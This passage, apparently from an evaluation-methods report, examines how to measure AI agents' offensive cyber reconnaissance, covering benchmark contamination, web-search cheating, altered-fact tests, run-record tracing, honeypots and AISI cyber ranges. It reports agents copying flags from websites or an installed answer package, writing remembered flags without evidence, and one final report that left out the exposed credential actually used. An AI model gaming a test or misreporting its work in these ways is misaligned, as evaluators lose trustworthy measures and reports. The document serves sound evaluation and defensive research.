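| EnIGMA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| D-CIPHER, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Average | 14.4% | 6.3% |

All six combinations did about twice as well on the reused challenges. Solutions to many of these were public before the models' training cutoffs, so contamination is a natural explanation. That explanation is weaker if the reused challenges were also easier.

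Lee and colleagues matched difficulty only loosely, using the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, gives each event based on participation, results and community votes. The live events had an average weight of 39.6 and the reused ones 31.6, which would make the live challenges somewhat harder. But two events with weights of 55 and 69 raise the live average, and the other three are all below 25. A weight also describes a whole event, so it doesn't show how many easy challenges each set contains. That number matters because an agent that solves one challenge in ten probably solves the easiest ones.

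The mix of subjects could also affect the scores. On the reused benchmark, the agents solved about 27% of the miscellaneous challenges, 18% of those that involve analysing a compiled program, and only 5% of the digital forensics challenges. They would therefore score lower on a live event with more forensics, even without contamination. Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive, which seems right.

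An evaluator with more control could match the sets properly by writing, for each old target, a new one with the same type of weakness and number of clues but a different product. Human testers who know neither set then attempt both. If they solve 60% of each set, while the model solves 60% of the old one and 30% of the new one, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the model's drop.

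Live targets have practical drawbacks too. Most of these competitions lasted about two days, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs often enough to measure how much the scores vary by chance. Players also publish solutions soon after a competition ends, and models can then look up or remember the answers, as they can with older challenges.

A new reconnaissance target may still be familiar to the model. If an evaluator sets up a new server and installs a ten-year-old version of a famous program, the model may recall the program's flaws. The target needs an invented product or a recently published weakness, along with the documents the model would need to identify it.

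Reused benchmarks may still be good enough to rank models. GPT-4.1 came first, Gemini 2.5 Flash second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet third on both sets. With only three models, though, two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six.

### Blocking or logging web search

Lee and colleagues also examined answers that agents looked up during a run. When they added web search to D-CIPHER and reran it on the reused benchmark, its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%.

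Across three models and 180 challenges, those percentages correspond to 68 and 130 solved out of 540, a gain of 62. The researchers found 71 cheating attempts in the logs. In 63, the agent copied a flag from a website or code repository, and in the other 8 it used a published explanation of the solution. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the answers, and printed the flag for the challenge it was working on.

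So copying could account for the whole gain, but some of the 71 attempts may have failed or involved challenges that the agent would have solved anyway. To find out, an evaluator would identify which of the 130 successes came from attempts in which the agent had opened a solution, and report the score with and without them.

The instructions probably encouraged the copying. They required the agent to begin with a web search, and the version for one category of challenge suggested researching "techniques and solutions". An agent allowed to search but not given this advice might copy less. Searching isn't necessarily cheating, though. In one run, the agent read general guides to a type of challenge and then analysed the program itself, much as a human player would.

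The simplest protection is to switch search off. Jang and colleagues disabled web search and the agents' other built-in tools, and let them act only through tools the benchmark provided. The evaluator also has to restrict the test machine's network access, because agents can reach the internet without a search tool. The D-CIPHER agents opened web pages from the command line, and the one that found the answer package did so by installing ordinary software.

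Switching off search also removes the vulnerability records that a reconnaissance test may need. The evaluator can supply those records from a saved collection that excludes published solutions to the test targets.

Evaluators can also change a test so that published answers are wrong. Jang and colleagues generate new secret values every time a Linux test machine starts, so an agent can't succeed by repeating a value from an earlier run. Changing the flags in this way would have made the 63 copied flags wrong, although an agent could still have followed a published explanation to find the new flag. In a reconnaissance test, the evaluator can vary the target's version or settings between runs, so that the weakness named in a published solution is present in only some of them.

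Logging an agent's searches has an advantage over blocking them, because it shows what the agent does when it can search. But a log with no searches only rules out that the agent looked up the answer. An agent that gives the right CVE ID without searching may have inferred the vulnerability and remembered its ID, or remembered both.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

One easy test is to tell the model not to use its memory. Lee and colleagues added an instruction to D-CIPHER's prompt telling it to rely on its own reasoning and not to use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the challenge. Across GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 (13.6% to 9.7%). The researchers take this as a sign that much of the original success came from recalling known solutions.

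The score could also fall for other reasons. All of a model's knowledge of security comes from pre-training, including what it needs to analyse a program, so a model that obeys the instruction might avoid using that knowledge too. It is also unclear whether a model can identify which of its ideas come from a remembered solution. An evaluator could test for these effects by giving the same instruction on new challenges, which have no solution to remember. If the score falls by a third there too, the instruction is harming ordinary problem-solving.

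### Renaming products

Evaluators can also change the target instead of the model's memory. Renaming replaces a well-known product's name with an invented one and keeps everything else the same. If the score falls, the name was probably helping the model find the answer.

The new name has to appear everywhere, including page titles, file names, error messages and the vulnerability records in the search collection. The model may still identify the product from one remaining old file name, a distinctive page layout or an unusual sequence of version numbers. An unchanged score can therefore mean either that the model didn't depend on memory or that the disguise failed. Asking the model afterwards which real product the target resembles is a quick way to check whether the disguise worked.

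A lower score is also ambiguous, because renaming the product hides legitimate background knowledge as well as the remembered answer. Someone who knows a product also knows how it normally behaves, for example that its preview function is off by default.

### Changing a fact so that the remembered answer is wrong

An altered-fact test is more revealing because it makes the context conflict with the model's memory. In the original version of a task, the invented file server Tarnwick Relay runs release 4.2.1, which has a well-known flaw in its preview function. In the altered version, it runs 4.2.4, which fixes that flaw but introduces a less well-known one in the upload function. The records are otherwise identical, and the model has to choose which of five weaknesses applies.

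Suppose the evaluator builds 100 pairs like this from well-known products, with these results:

| Result | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Right on the original | 80 |
| Right on the altered version | 50 |
| Wrong on the altered version, repeating the original answer | 35 |
| Wrong on the altered version, with some other answer | 15 |

The score falls by 30 points, and 35 of the 50 errors (70%) repeat the answer that was right for the original question. Each question has five options, so if the model had picked among the four wrong ones at random, only 12 or 13 of the 50 errors would have matched the original answer. The model was evidently biased toward that answer.

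Memory is the most likely explanation, because the original answer is also the well-known one. If so, the model gave a remembered answer in up to 35 of the 100 altered tasks, even though the context contradicted it. The original score of 80 would then be a poor measure of how well the model reads evidence, because memory and evidence led to the same answer on the original tasks.

The totals don't show how the results pair up. The model got 20 originals wrong, so between 15 and 35 of the 35 repeated answers come from pairs in which it got the original right. If all 35 do, the model consistently gave the familiar answer whatever the evidence. If only 15 do, many of the errors come from pairs that the model found difficult in both versions. The evaluator should also report how many of the repeated answers come from pairs in which the model got the original right.

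To separate memory from other causes, the evaluator can run the same pairs with invented names. Suppose this gives the following scores:

| | Right on the original | Right on the altered version | Repeats the original answer on the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known name | 80 | 50 | 35 |
| Invented name | 65 | 62 | 10 |

With invented names, the model does almost equally well on both versions, so the altered tasks aren't much harder. It still repeats the original answer 10 times on the altered tasks, perhaps because it overlooks the new release number. The well-known name adds 25 repetitions, raises the original score by 15 points, and lowers the altered score by 12. On an unfamiliar product, this model would probably be right a little over 60% of the time, which is between the 80 and 50 it scored with the well-known name.

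Changing the target is better than editing the vulnerability record, because both versions of the task are then possible in the real world. Suppose the evaluator instead leaves the server at release 4.2.1 and edits the record so that it lists only releases up to 4.1.9. If the product is real, the edited record is false, and a model that remembers the true range may have good reason to distrust it. If the evaluator does edit a document, the instructions should say that the document is correct for the purposes of the test.

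### When a repeated answer is only a habit

The number of possible answers also matters. If the model can answer only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", every error on an altered version repeats the original answer, so the 35 out of 50 would be uninformative.

CWE-Trace shows how an altered-fact test could mislead. Its pairs of vulnerable and patched code work like such a test, with two possible answers. One version of DeepSeek-R1 called nearly everything vulnerable, so it was right about 96.1% of the older vulnerable code but only 4.5% of the patched code. Someone who saw only these two percentages might conclude that the model remembered the famous flaws and ignored the patches.

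But it scored almost the same on code from 2025, which it couldn't have remembered because that code came well after its training cutoff. It correctly classified 91.3% of the vulnerable code and 8.7% of the patched code, because it tended to answer "vulnerable" either way. GPT-4.1-mini tended to answer "not vulnerable", and correctly classified 5.7% of the older vulnerable code and 93.6% of the patched code.

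Such tendencies can also change with the wording of the question. Mistral, another of the eight models, recognised 88.2% of the older vulnerable code when asked an open question. When the prompt named a type of weakness to check for, it recognised only 20.1%, while its score on patched code rose from 10.5% to 73.9%. An evaluator who changes the question's wording as well as the fact could mistake such a shift for a response to the evidence, so both versions of a pair should word the question the same way.

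## Reading the record of a run

Renaming products and altering facts can show that a model relies on memory across a set of targets, but not where it got a particular conclusion. To find that out, an evaluator has to read the record of the run: the agent's actions, the text they returned, any reasoning the model wrote, and its final answer. The record should also include the model's context at each step, because the surrounding program may have shortened or deleted an observation before the model could use it.

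### Tracing three claims to their sources

The evaluator first splits the final answer into separate claims, so "the server runs 4.2.1 and allows uploads" becomes two. The evaluator then finds where each claim first appears in the record and checks whether an observation or a retrieved document supports it.

Suppose an agent examines a server running Tarnwick Relay, the invented file-transfer product with a famous link-preview flaw, CVE-1900-0417. The record has four steps.

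1. The agent opens the front page, where a banner gives the version as 4.2.1.
2. It opens a shared folder and finds that visitors can upload files without logging in.
3. It searches a vulnerability database for upload flaws in Tarnwick Relay. One record describes a flaw in versions 4.2.0 to 4.2.2 that lets anyone who can upload files overwrite other people's.
4. It reports that visitors can overwrite files, that CVE-1900-0417 also applies, and that the administrator's account still has its factory password.

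| Claim | First appears in | Support in the record | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors can overwrite files | The database record (step 3) | The banner, the upload page and the database record | Observation and retrieved document |
| CVE-1900-0417 applies | The final report (step 4) | A version number, but nothing about the flaw or the preview setting | Memory |
| The administrator has the factory password | The final report (step 4) | None | Guess |

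Even if all three claims are true, the record supports only the first. The agent never checked whether link previews were on, and nothing it read mentioned CVE-1900-0417. The digits in that identifier are arbitrary, so the agent almost certainly remembered them. It could have made the password claim about any server, and it never tested that claim.

Where a claim came from is a separate question from whether the evidence supports it. Suppose the agent had typed CVE-1900-0417 into its search, read the record and then confirmed that previews were on. The identifier would still have come from memory, but the evidence would support the conclusion. A client who wants a reliable report cares mainly about the evidence, but an evaluator predicting how the model would do on an unfamiliar product also needs to know where the claim came from.

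Even the claim about overwriting files may come partly from memory. The model may have recalled the upload flaw as soon as the product's name appeared, and the search may only have confirmed it. A record shows when a claim was first written down, so it can reveal missing support but can't rule out memory. Repeating the run with the same target under an invented name would help rule it out.

### How CTF-ABACUS traces a flag

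Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, automated this kind of tracing for capture-the-flag challenges. Their system, CTF-ABACUS, analysed 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four public benchmarks. The models were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max, GLM 5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each attempt had a $3 limit and ran in D-CIPHER, an agent program that Lee and colleagues also used.

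A flag is easier to trace than a claim about a weakness because it is a unique string. CTF-ABACUS finds where the flag first appears and records whether it came from the test environment, an outside source or the model's own reasoning. The exploit, meaning the first step that actually attacks the target's weakness, is harder to find. The researchers had no reference solutions to compare with, so they had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each judge every attempt, producing 2,870 profiles. Using judges from two developers makes it easier to notice if one favours its own developer's models.

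CTF-ABACUS counts an attempt as a genuine solve if the exploit comes before the flag appears in the target's output. If the flag appears there but the judge finds no exploit, it labels the attempt an "undemonstrated exploit".

Security researchers then re-judged 92 results without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its "genuine solve" verdicts and 86.7% of its "undemonstrated exploit" verdicts. If they disagreed at the same rates across all the flags, about 50 would leave the genuine group and 20 would join it, lowering its share of the total by only about three percentage points.

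### Flags without a demonstrated exploit

The models recovered 1,056 flags. The counts below use Claude's judgements together with the human checks.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited the target first | about 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Found it exposed, without an exploit | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
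| Guessed it, found it leaked in the run's own context, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Demonstrated exploits accounted for 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. The next table gives the median of the six models for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Attempts that recovered the flag | Recovered flags with a demonstrated exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
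| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| CyBench | 36% | 62% |

CyBench was by far the hardest of the four benchmarks and had the smallest share of demonstrated exploits. A harder benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily provide better evidence of skill.

Counting only demonstrated exploits lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. These figures must be percentage points, because 27% of the recovered flags lost their credit and relative losses would average about 27%. The losses differed by only about five points between models, but this changed the ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall and −0.06 on Hack The Box, where the two orders were almost unrelated. With only six models, a few close scores can produce correlations this low.

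The evaluator needs to read the whole record, not just the command that produced the flag. Milner and colleagues tried a keyword detector that looked only at that command, and it marked 28.2% of the flags with a demonstrated exploit and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. The same command can be part of a real analysis in one run and print an exposed flag in another. Summaries of the whole run, such as the mix of tools the agent used, did little better than chance at telling the two kinds of flag apart.

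The evaluator has to trace each attempt rather than just discard the faulty challenges, because the same challenge can test one model's skill and reveal the answer to another. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3% had some successful attempts with a demonstrated exploit and some without. Only five exposed the flag to all six models.

### When the answer first appears in the reasoning

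If an answer first appears in the model's reasoning, with no tool output to show where it came from, that doesn't prove the model memorised it. The model may have decoded a message without running a program, which leaves no tool output containing the result. In CTF-ABACUS, human reviewers found that models had derived 115 of the 127 flags that first appeared this way and recalled only 9. Of the other three, one had leaked from the run's own context, one was a guess, and one remained unclear.

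In reconnaissance, if a banner gives version 3.6 and a record lists versions 3.4 to 3.6 as affected, the conclusion that the server runs an affected version may appear only in the model's reasoning. The evaluator should check whether that conclusion follows from the two texts. But if a CVE number first appears in the reasoning and nowhere in the context, the model must have recalled or guessed it.

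In one of the recalled cases, a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent had to run a program to get the flag but couldn't download the program. It called the challenge "well-known" and wrote the flag anyway. In another attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target and found a published solution that contained the flag. Both agents lacked access to the evidence they needed, so an evaluator should confirm that the target was working before concluding anything about how a model prefers to solve problems.

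Looked-up flags were also rare, at 8 of the 1,056, although Lee and colleagues found many when they told D-CIPHER to begin with a web search. But these counts cover only the flags themselves. A model that remembered how to solve a challenge and then carried out the solution would count as having demonstrated an exploit, so the low number of recalled flags doesn't show that training on old challenges had little effect.

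### Reconnaissance steps and recognition

Reconnaissance made up 52% of the agents' steps in CTF-ABACUS, compared with 19% for vulnerability analysis and 15% for exploitation. This seems to conflict with Underhill (2026), who reported from the BSides 2026 security conference that many models relied on recognising patterns instead of following the usual order of reconnaissance, enumeration and exploitation.

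*Watching Agents Work*, by Tarun Koyalwar of the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes tests of Anthropic models up to Opus 4.8 and four open models on 54 web targets. The agents had no source code or hints, and the prompt gave them no method. Before most successful attacks, the model had guessed the exact type of flaw to test on a page, with reasoning such as "this is classic SSRF". (SSRF, or server-side request forgery, is a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests for them.) These guesses were usually right, and they were cheaper and faster than exploring the whole application.

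The two findings are compatible. The 52% measures how agents spent their steps, while Koyalwar describes how models chose a weakness. An agent might guess the flaw from the first page and then spend 20 steps probing the service to find where to test it. CTF-ABACUS partly supports Koyalwar's account, because only 46.1% of the attempts with a demonstrated exploit included a step labelled as vulnerability analysis. In the rest, the agent may have recognised the flaw at once, or analysed it in its reasoning, which CTF-ABACUS doesn't count as a step. The challenges also differed, since CTF-ABACUS included cryptography and forensics as well as websites.

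Koyalwar also read 54 failures by hand. The agent had attacked the right flaw in 46 of them and had clearly failed to find it in only one. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, by contrast, recorded a missed identification in nearly half of its runs without a knowledge base. The two studies counted different things, since an agent that tests the right input field has found the flaw by Koyalwar's standard, even if it never gives a CVE number.

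Recognition is hard to classify as either inference or memory, because the model connects something on the page to a type of flaw it learned about in training, as an experienced human tester would. The result is a guess, so the evaluator should look for a later step that tested it. If the agent tests an input field and gets the reply that the flaw would produce, that observation supports the claim, even though the idea came from memory. The claim is unsupported if the agent reports the guess without testing it.

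The final report is a poor substitute for the record. In one of Koyalwar's runs, the agent had a working attack on a database flaw by turn 6, but at turn 11 it found an exposed credential and used that to get the flag. Its report described an ordinary solve and left out the credential. The record can also be incomplete. Koyalwar could read the open models' reasoning but only summaries of the closed models' reasoning, and these left out much of what was needed. A claim that seems to appear first in a closed model's final answer may have appeared much earlier in hidden reasoning.

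Koyalwar's findings come from a company post, and the supporting data is reserved for the conference talk. The findings rest largely on one person's reading of the logs. Deciding whether a model recognised a flaw or worked it out takes judgement, so it would be useful to know how often a second reader agreed.

### How evidence gets lost in long runs

Agents also fail to use evidence they have already found. One of Koyalwar's agents read the right hostname in a configuration file and then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong one. Another named the relevant CVE and technique three times over 40 turns, but did something else each time.

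Long tool output is one likely cause, as in the tests by Huang and colleagues. If the agent program had already cut the hostname from the context, the model couldn't have read it again. If it was still there, the model overlooked it or failed to act on it.

An evaluator can restart the agent several times from the point just before the mistake. Suppose the agent uses the right hostname in 2 of 10 restarts, but in 9 of 10 when the evaluator repeats the hostname at the end of the context. The model can evidently use the hostname but usually fails to find it in the rest of the context. If repeating the hostname makes no difference, the problem lies in how the agent acts on what it knows. Repeated runs matter because, as Koyalwar cautions, a model may fail one run at a task it can do.

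During a long run, an agent can also start treating a guess as a fact. Suppose an agent sees a page layout and writes "probably Tarnwick Relay 4.2". Ten steps later, the program summarises the context and records the product as "Tarnwick Relay 4.2". The model can no longer tell that this was a guess, and it rejects a record for version 4.1 that actually applies. The final reasoning will look sound to an evaluator who reads only the last few steps. To catch the error, the evaluator has to trace each entry in the agent's notes back to an observation and check that any doubt in the original wording is still there.

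An agent sometimes makes claims about a target it has not contacted. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave PentestGPT 1,008 opportunities to examine honeypots, decoy systems that defenders set up to attract and study attackers. It reached a verdict in only 382 cases, got stuck without one in 511, and in the other 115 reported a finding about a port it had never contacted. A record of network traffic exposes such claims because it contains no reply that could support them. The researchers' own agent used fixed probes that always returned a result, and it made no such claims.

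A program can also require a check before the agent treats something as established. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on agents moving between machines on a simulated company network. Each scenario had nine or ten tasks. A judge model accepted a task as complete only if the results met a stated condition, and the planner then added the confirmed facts to its notes. Agents still failed often, partly because they mishandled credentials and lost track of the current state. An expert's plan helped, but failures remained frequent. Checking facts before they enter the notes doesn't ensure that the agent uses them correctly later. These tasks came after the initial break-in, so the failure rates may not apply to reconnaissance.

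### What honeypots show about checking

A honeypot is designed to return false or misleading observations. It can show whether a model compares observations with one another or accepts whatever a service returns.

Cordeiro and colleagues tested three open models on honeypots that imitated a remote-login server and several industrial devices. Both versions of the test used the same probes. One version gave the model only the raw probe output, while the other also pointed out known signs of a honeypot and explained how to interpret them. With this help, correct identification rose from 19% to 97%.

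The researchers conclude that the models lacked the right framing rather than evidence, since the signs were present about equally often in both versions. But the longer prompt also helped by picking out the relevant signs and giving the model a rule for classifying them. The 97% mostly shows that models can apply a rule written for these particular honeypots, so we can infer little from it about how they would handle unfamiliar false evidence.

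The results without help show more about whether models check on their own, and they varied by service. The models identified 68% of the fake login servers, in one case because the server accepted nonsensical usernames and passwords. They identified 38% of the fake web pages, but only 9 of the 648 other industrial services (1%). The researchers suggest this is because models have seen more training data about common internet services. A model can only detect a wrong reply if it has learned what a genuine one looks like, so checking requires some memory.

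The test also needed more genuine services. The login server could be fake, real or absent, but the industrial services were always either fake or absent. A model that called every industrial device a honeypot would have scored 100% on them without checking anything. The reported false-alarm rate of 0.7% comes only from the real login server and would amount to one mistake in 144 runs.

Cordeiro and colleagues recorded the signs that a model cited for each honeypot verdict, and marked a verdict as unsupported if the model cited none. This check is useful, but a model can cite a sign that is not good evidence. In one case, a model correctly identified a fake web page because its files were dated 1993 and its clock showed a "future" date of 16 July 2026. The paper appeared in September 2026, so the clock was quite possibly correct on the day of the test, and the model may have labelled the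 date as future because its training had ended earlier. The clock did show that date, but only the 1993 date was good evidence for the verdict. Evaluators therefore have to check that a cited observation supports the verdict, as well as that it exists.

### Agents that report false evidence

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) studied whether false evidence reaches an agent's final report. They planted fake secrets around vulnerable web applications and tested ARTEX, an open-source attack program running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent had instructions to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and to verify them against the application.

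ARTEX still reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, or 27% of the 110 valid runs. In 20 of the 30, it had no working exploit, so the secret came only from the bait. In 5, it correctly described one item as a decoy but reported another fake as real, so recognising one piece of false evidence evidently didn't make it check the rest.

The agent may never have found a fake secret in some of the other 80 valid runs, so they don't show that it checked its evidence 73% of the time. A better measure would divide the number of false reports by the number of runs in which the agent saw a fake. The researchers also captured only one value per run, so a report could contain other false findings that they didn't count. Every agent received the warning, so the study can't show whether it helped.

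The fall in successful attacks is a poor measure of whether agents believed the false evidence. In the same study, successful attacks by ARTEX on the real applications fell from 20 of 40 to none. But a router sent the agent to an isolated copy of the application once its behaviour marked it as an attacker, and in about half of the runs the agent's exploit worked there. The agent often understood the software correctly but was wrong about which machine it was attacking. Tracebit (2026), a company report on seven models tested in a cloud environment, found that deception lowered the average number of objectives achieved per run from 2.48 to 0.23, but that figure alone doesn't show what the models believed either.

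Agents may also act on evidence they don't believe. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human security testers. In *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, an interview sponsored by Horizon3, Kantrowitz quotes the company's chief executive as saying that models took decoys 92% of the time and expert humans 37%, even though the models often described an item as looking like a trap. The study used a questionnaire about which items to pursue, so a wrong choice may have had no consequences for the model. Someone asked to find every possible weakness might also reasonably open a suspicious file. Evaluators should ask what a model believes about an item separately from what it would do next.

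A misleading service can also influence an agent without stating anything false. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that demanded information before releasing something valuable. One made an optional part of its connection protocol mandatory and used it to ask the agent to name its model. The researchers could use the names agents gave and their writing style to identify the attacking model, out of 15, with about 90% accuracy. The agents complied with an unusual request, but this is weaker evidence about whether they would believe an unusual claim.

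### Building a test with false observations

Real software with one deliberate falsehood is a better target than a machine simulated by a language model. A model can produce realistic replies to almost any request, but its replies often contradict each other. *ReconPotBench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,032 three-step sequences of reconnaissance commands. Depending on the model, the simulated machine stayed consistent in only 7% to 21% of the sequences that could be scored, compared with 45% for Cowrie, a conventional honeypot with mostly fixed replies. A careful agent could use such contradictions to detect a decoy, and an evaluator can't write a reliable answer key for a server whose network address changes between replies.

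Suppose the evaluator builds 100 servers running Selwick Diary, an invented calendar application. The banner gives the true version on 50 servers and a false one on the other 50, where a public help page describes a function that exists only in the true version. The agent identifies the version correctly on 47 of the servers with a true banner and 18 of those with a false one. It repeats the false version from the banner on 30 of the remaining 32.

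The records of those 30 runs show two different problems. In 21, the agent had opened the help page and so had both pieces of evidence, but it either missed the contradiction or resolved it wrongly. In the other 9, it never looked for a second source. Telling the agent to confirm every version number in two places might fix those 9 runs but would probably help less in the other 21.

The evaluator can then repeat the test with a warning that some banners may be false. If the agent gets 40 of the false-banner servers right and still gets 47 of the others, the warning has made it check more carefully. If it gets 40 and 25, the warning has mainly made it reject more banners, including true ones.

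## Drawing conclusions about offensive capability

Suppose that with web search, a model names the right weakness on 85% of targets running well-known products but only 45% of targets running invented ones. On a simulated company network, it completes the full attack in one in ten attempts. All three figures can be accurate, but each gives a different impression of how dangerous the model is.

One view is that only inference on unfamiliar targets shows general capability, because a remembered answer doesn't carry over to a system nobody has written about. Another is that a test should give the model the tools an attacker would have, including search. A third is that only end-to-end outcomes matter for risk, because a correct diagnosis does no harm if the attack then fails.

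These views suit different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The 45% figure is most useful for forecasting how models will do on new systems. A developer deciding on safeguards should look at the 85% figure, since users will also have search. The one-in-ten figure is the best starting point for judging present danger, although it comes from a network that may not resemble real ones.

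### How AISI's ranges treat reconnaissance

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures whole attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. It started with public capture-the-flag challenges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved to its own ranges because the challenges were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defensive monitoring.

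One of these ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

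AISI describes the range as running from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover, but the agent starts with access to the network. It therefore does its reconnaissance inside a network, while most of the studies above tested reconnaissance of a server from outside. The task is still realistic. *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, by Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, points out that attackers begin their most intensive discovery after they break in, when they have to scan a network they don't know.

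The 32 steps form nine milestones, and progress through them counts towards the score, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI's posts give the average number of steps completed but no separate score for reconnaissance. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. Three of its ten attempts completed all 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. Because the steps are sequential, the agent usually found out enough to get past the halfway point. The average doesn't show whether the unfinished attempts stopped because the agent had overlooked something or because it couldn't carry out the next step.

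The newest result, from December 2026, is for a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11.

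| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route through the network | AISI planted one | AISI planted none |
| Starting position | Inside the network | Further inside than AISI intended, without login credentials |
| Hints and target details | Not stated in the April and May posts | None; the agent received only the objective |
| Internet access | Not stated in the April and May posts | Off |
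| Main result | Attempts completed and average steps | Runs that gained control of the research systems |

Zero Energy requires more inference, because the agents had no planted route to find. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. An evaluator would hope to see this behaviour in the record of a run.

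But a router misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the machines on the outside, so the result provides little evidence about reconnaissance from outside the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test runs that start outside the network separately from runs that start inside it. If a model then solved 90% of the inside runs and 30% of the outside runs, the difference would show how much getting in, including the outside reconnaissance, adds to the difficulty.

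### Thresholds and tests used by developers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has a High and a Critical threshold for cyber capability. Under the framework, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and in September it classified the model as Critical.

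Under either definition, a model has to do its own reconnaissance, but the threshold doesn't include a minimum reconnaissance score. A model that identifies every weakness and exploits none would not reach the threshold.

Some benchmarks that developers cite don't test reconnaissance. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that this benchmark measures whether a model can develop an exploit when it is given the vulnerability. A perfect score therefore doesn't show how well a model can find out which vulnerability a target has.

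Anthropic's claims about its Mythos models are more disputed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. In AISI's tests on the same network, The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint each completed 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer checkpoint completed 6.

### How much ten attempts can show

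It is tempting to conclude that the newer Mythos checkpoint was twice as good as the older one. With ten attempts each, chance could easily account for the difference. A confidence interval shows how wide a range of underlying success rates fits the result. For small numbers of runs, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, this gives (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

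| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The two Mythos intervals overlap from 31% to 60%. If the checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the checkpoints' success counts would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The attempts on The Last Ones therefore don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better, though it probably was, since it also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, that no model had solved before. With 50 attempts each, the same success rates would give intervals of 19% to 44% and 46% to 72%, which don't overlap.

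A model's failure to solve a range also doesn't prove that it can't. Zero successes in ten attempts gives a confidence interval of 0% to 28% for the success rate, so the model might still succeed once in every four or five attempts. This matters for safeguards because an attacker can usually try again.

These intervals cover only the variation between runs on the same network. Suppose a model always succeeds on half of all company networks and always fails on the others. Twelve attempts on one network will produce either 12 successes, with an interval of 76% to 100%, or none, with an interval of 0% to 24%. Neither interval contains the model's true average of 50%. To estimate performance across networks, an evaluator needs to test more networks, even if that means fewer runs on each.

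### Forecasting from unfamiliar targets

If contamination has raised a model's score, a forecaster can infer little from the score about new systems. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's release, compares the model's 100% score on ExploitBench with its 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Familiarity may explain much of that gap, but the new version exists because the old one no longer separated the best models, so its tasks may also be harder. Harder tasks may also help explain the result in CTFusion, where agents solved about half as many challenges in live competitions as on a reused benchmark.

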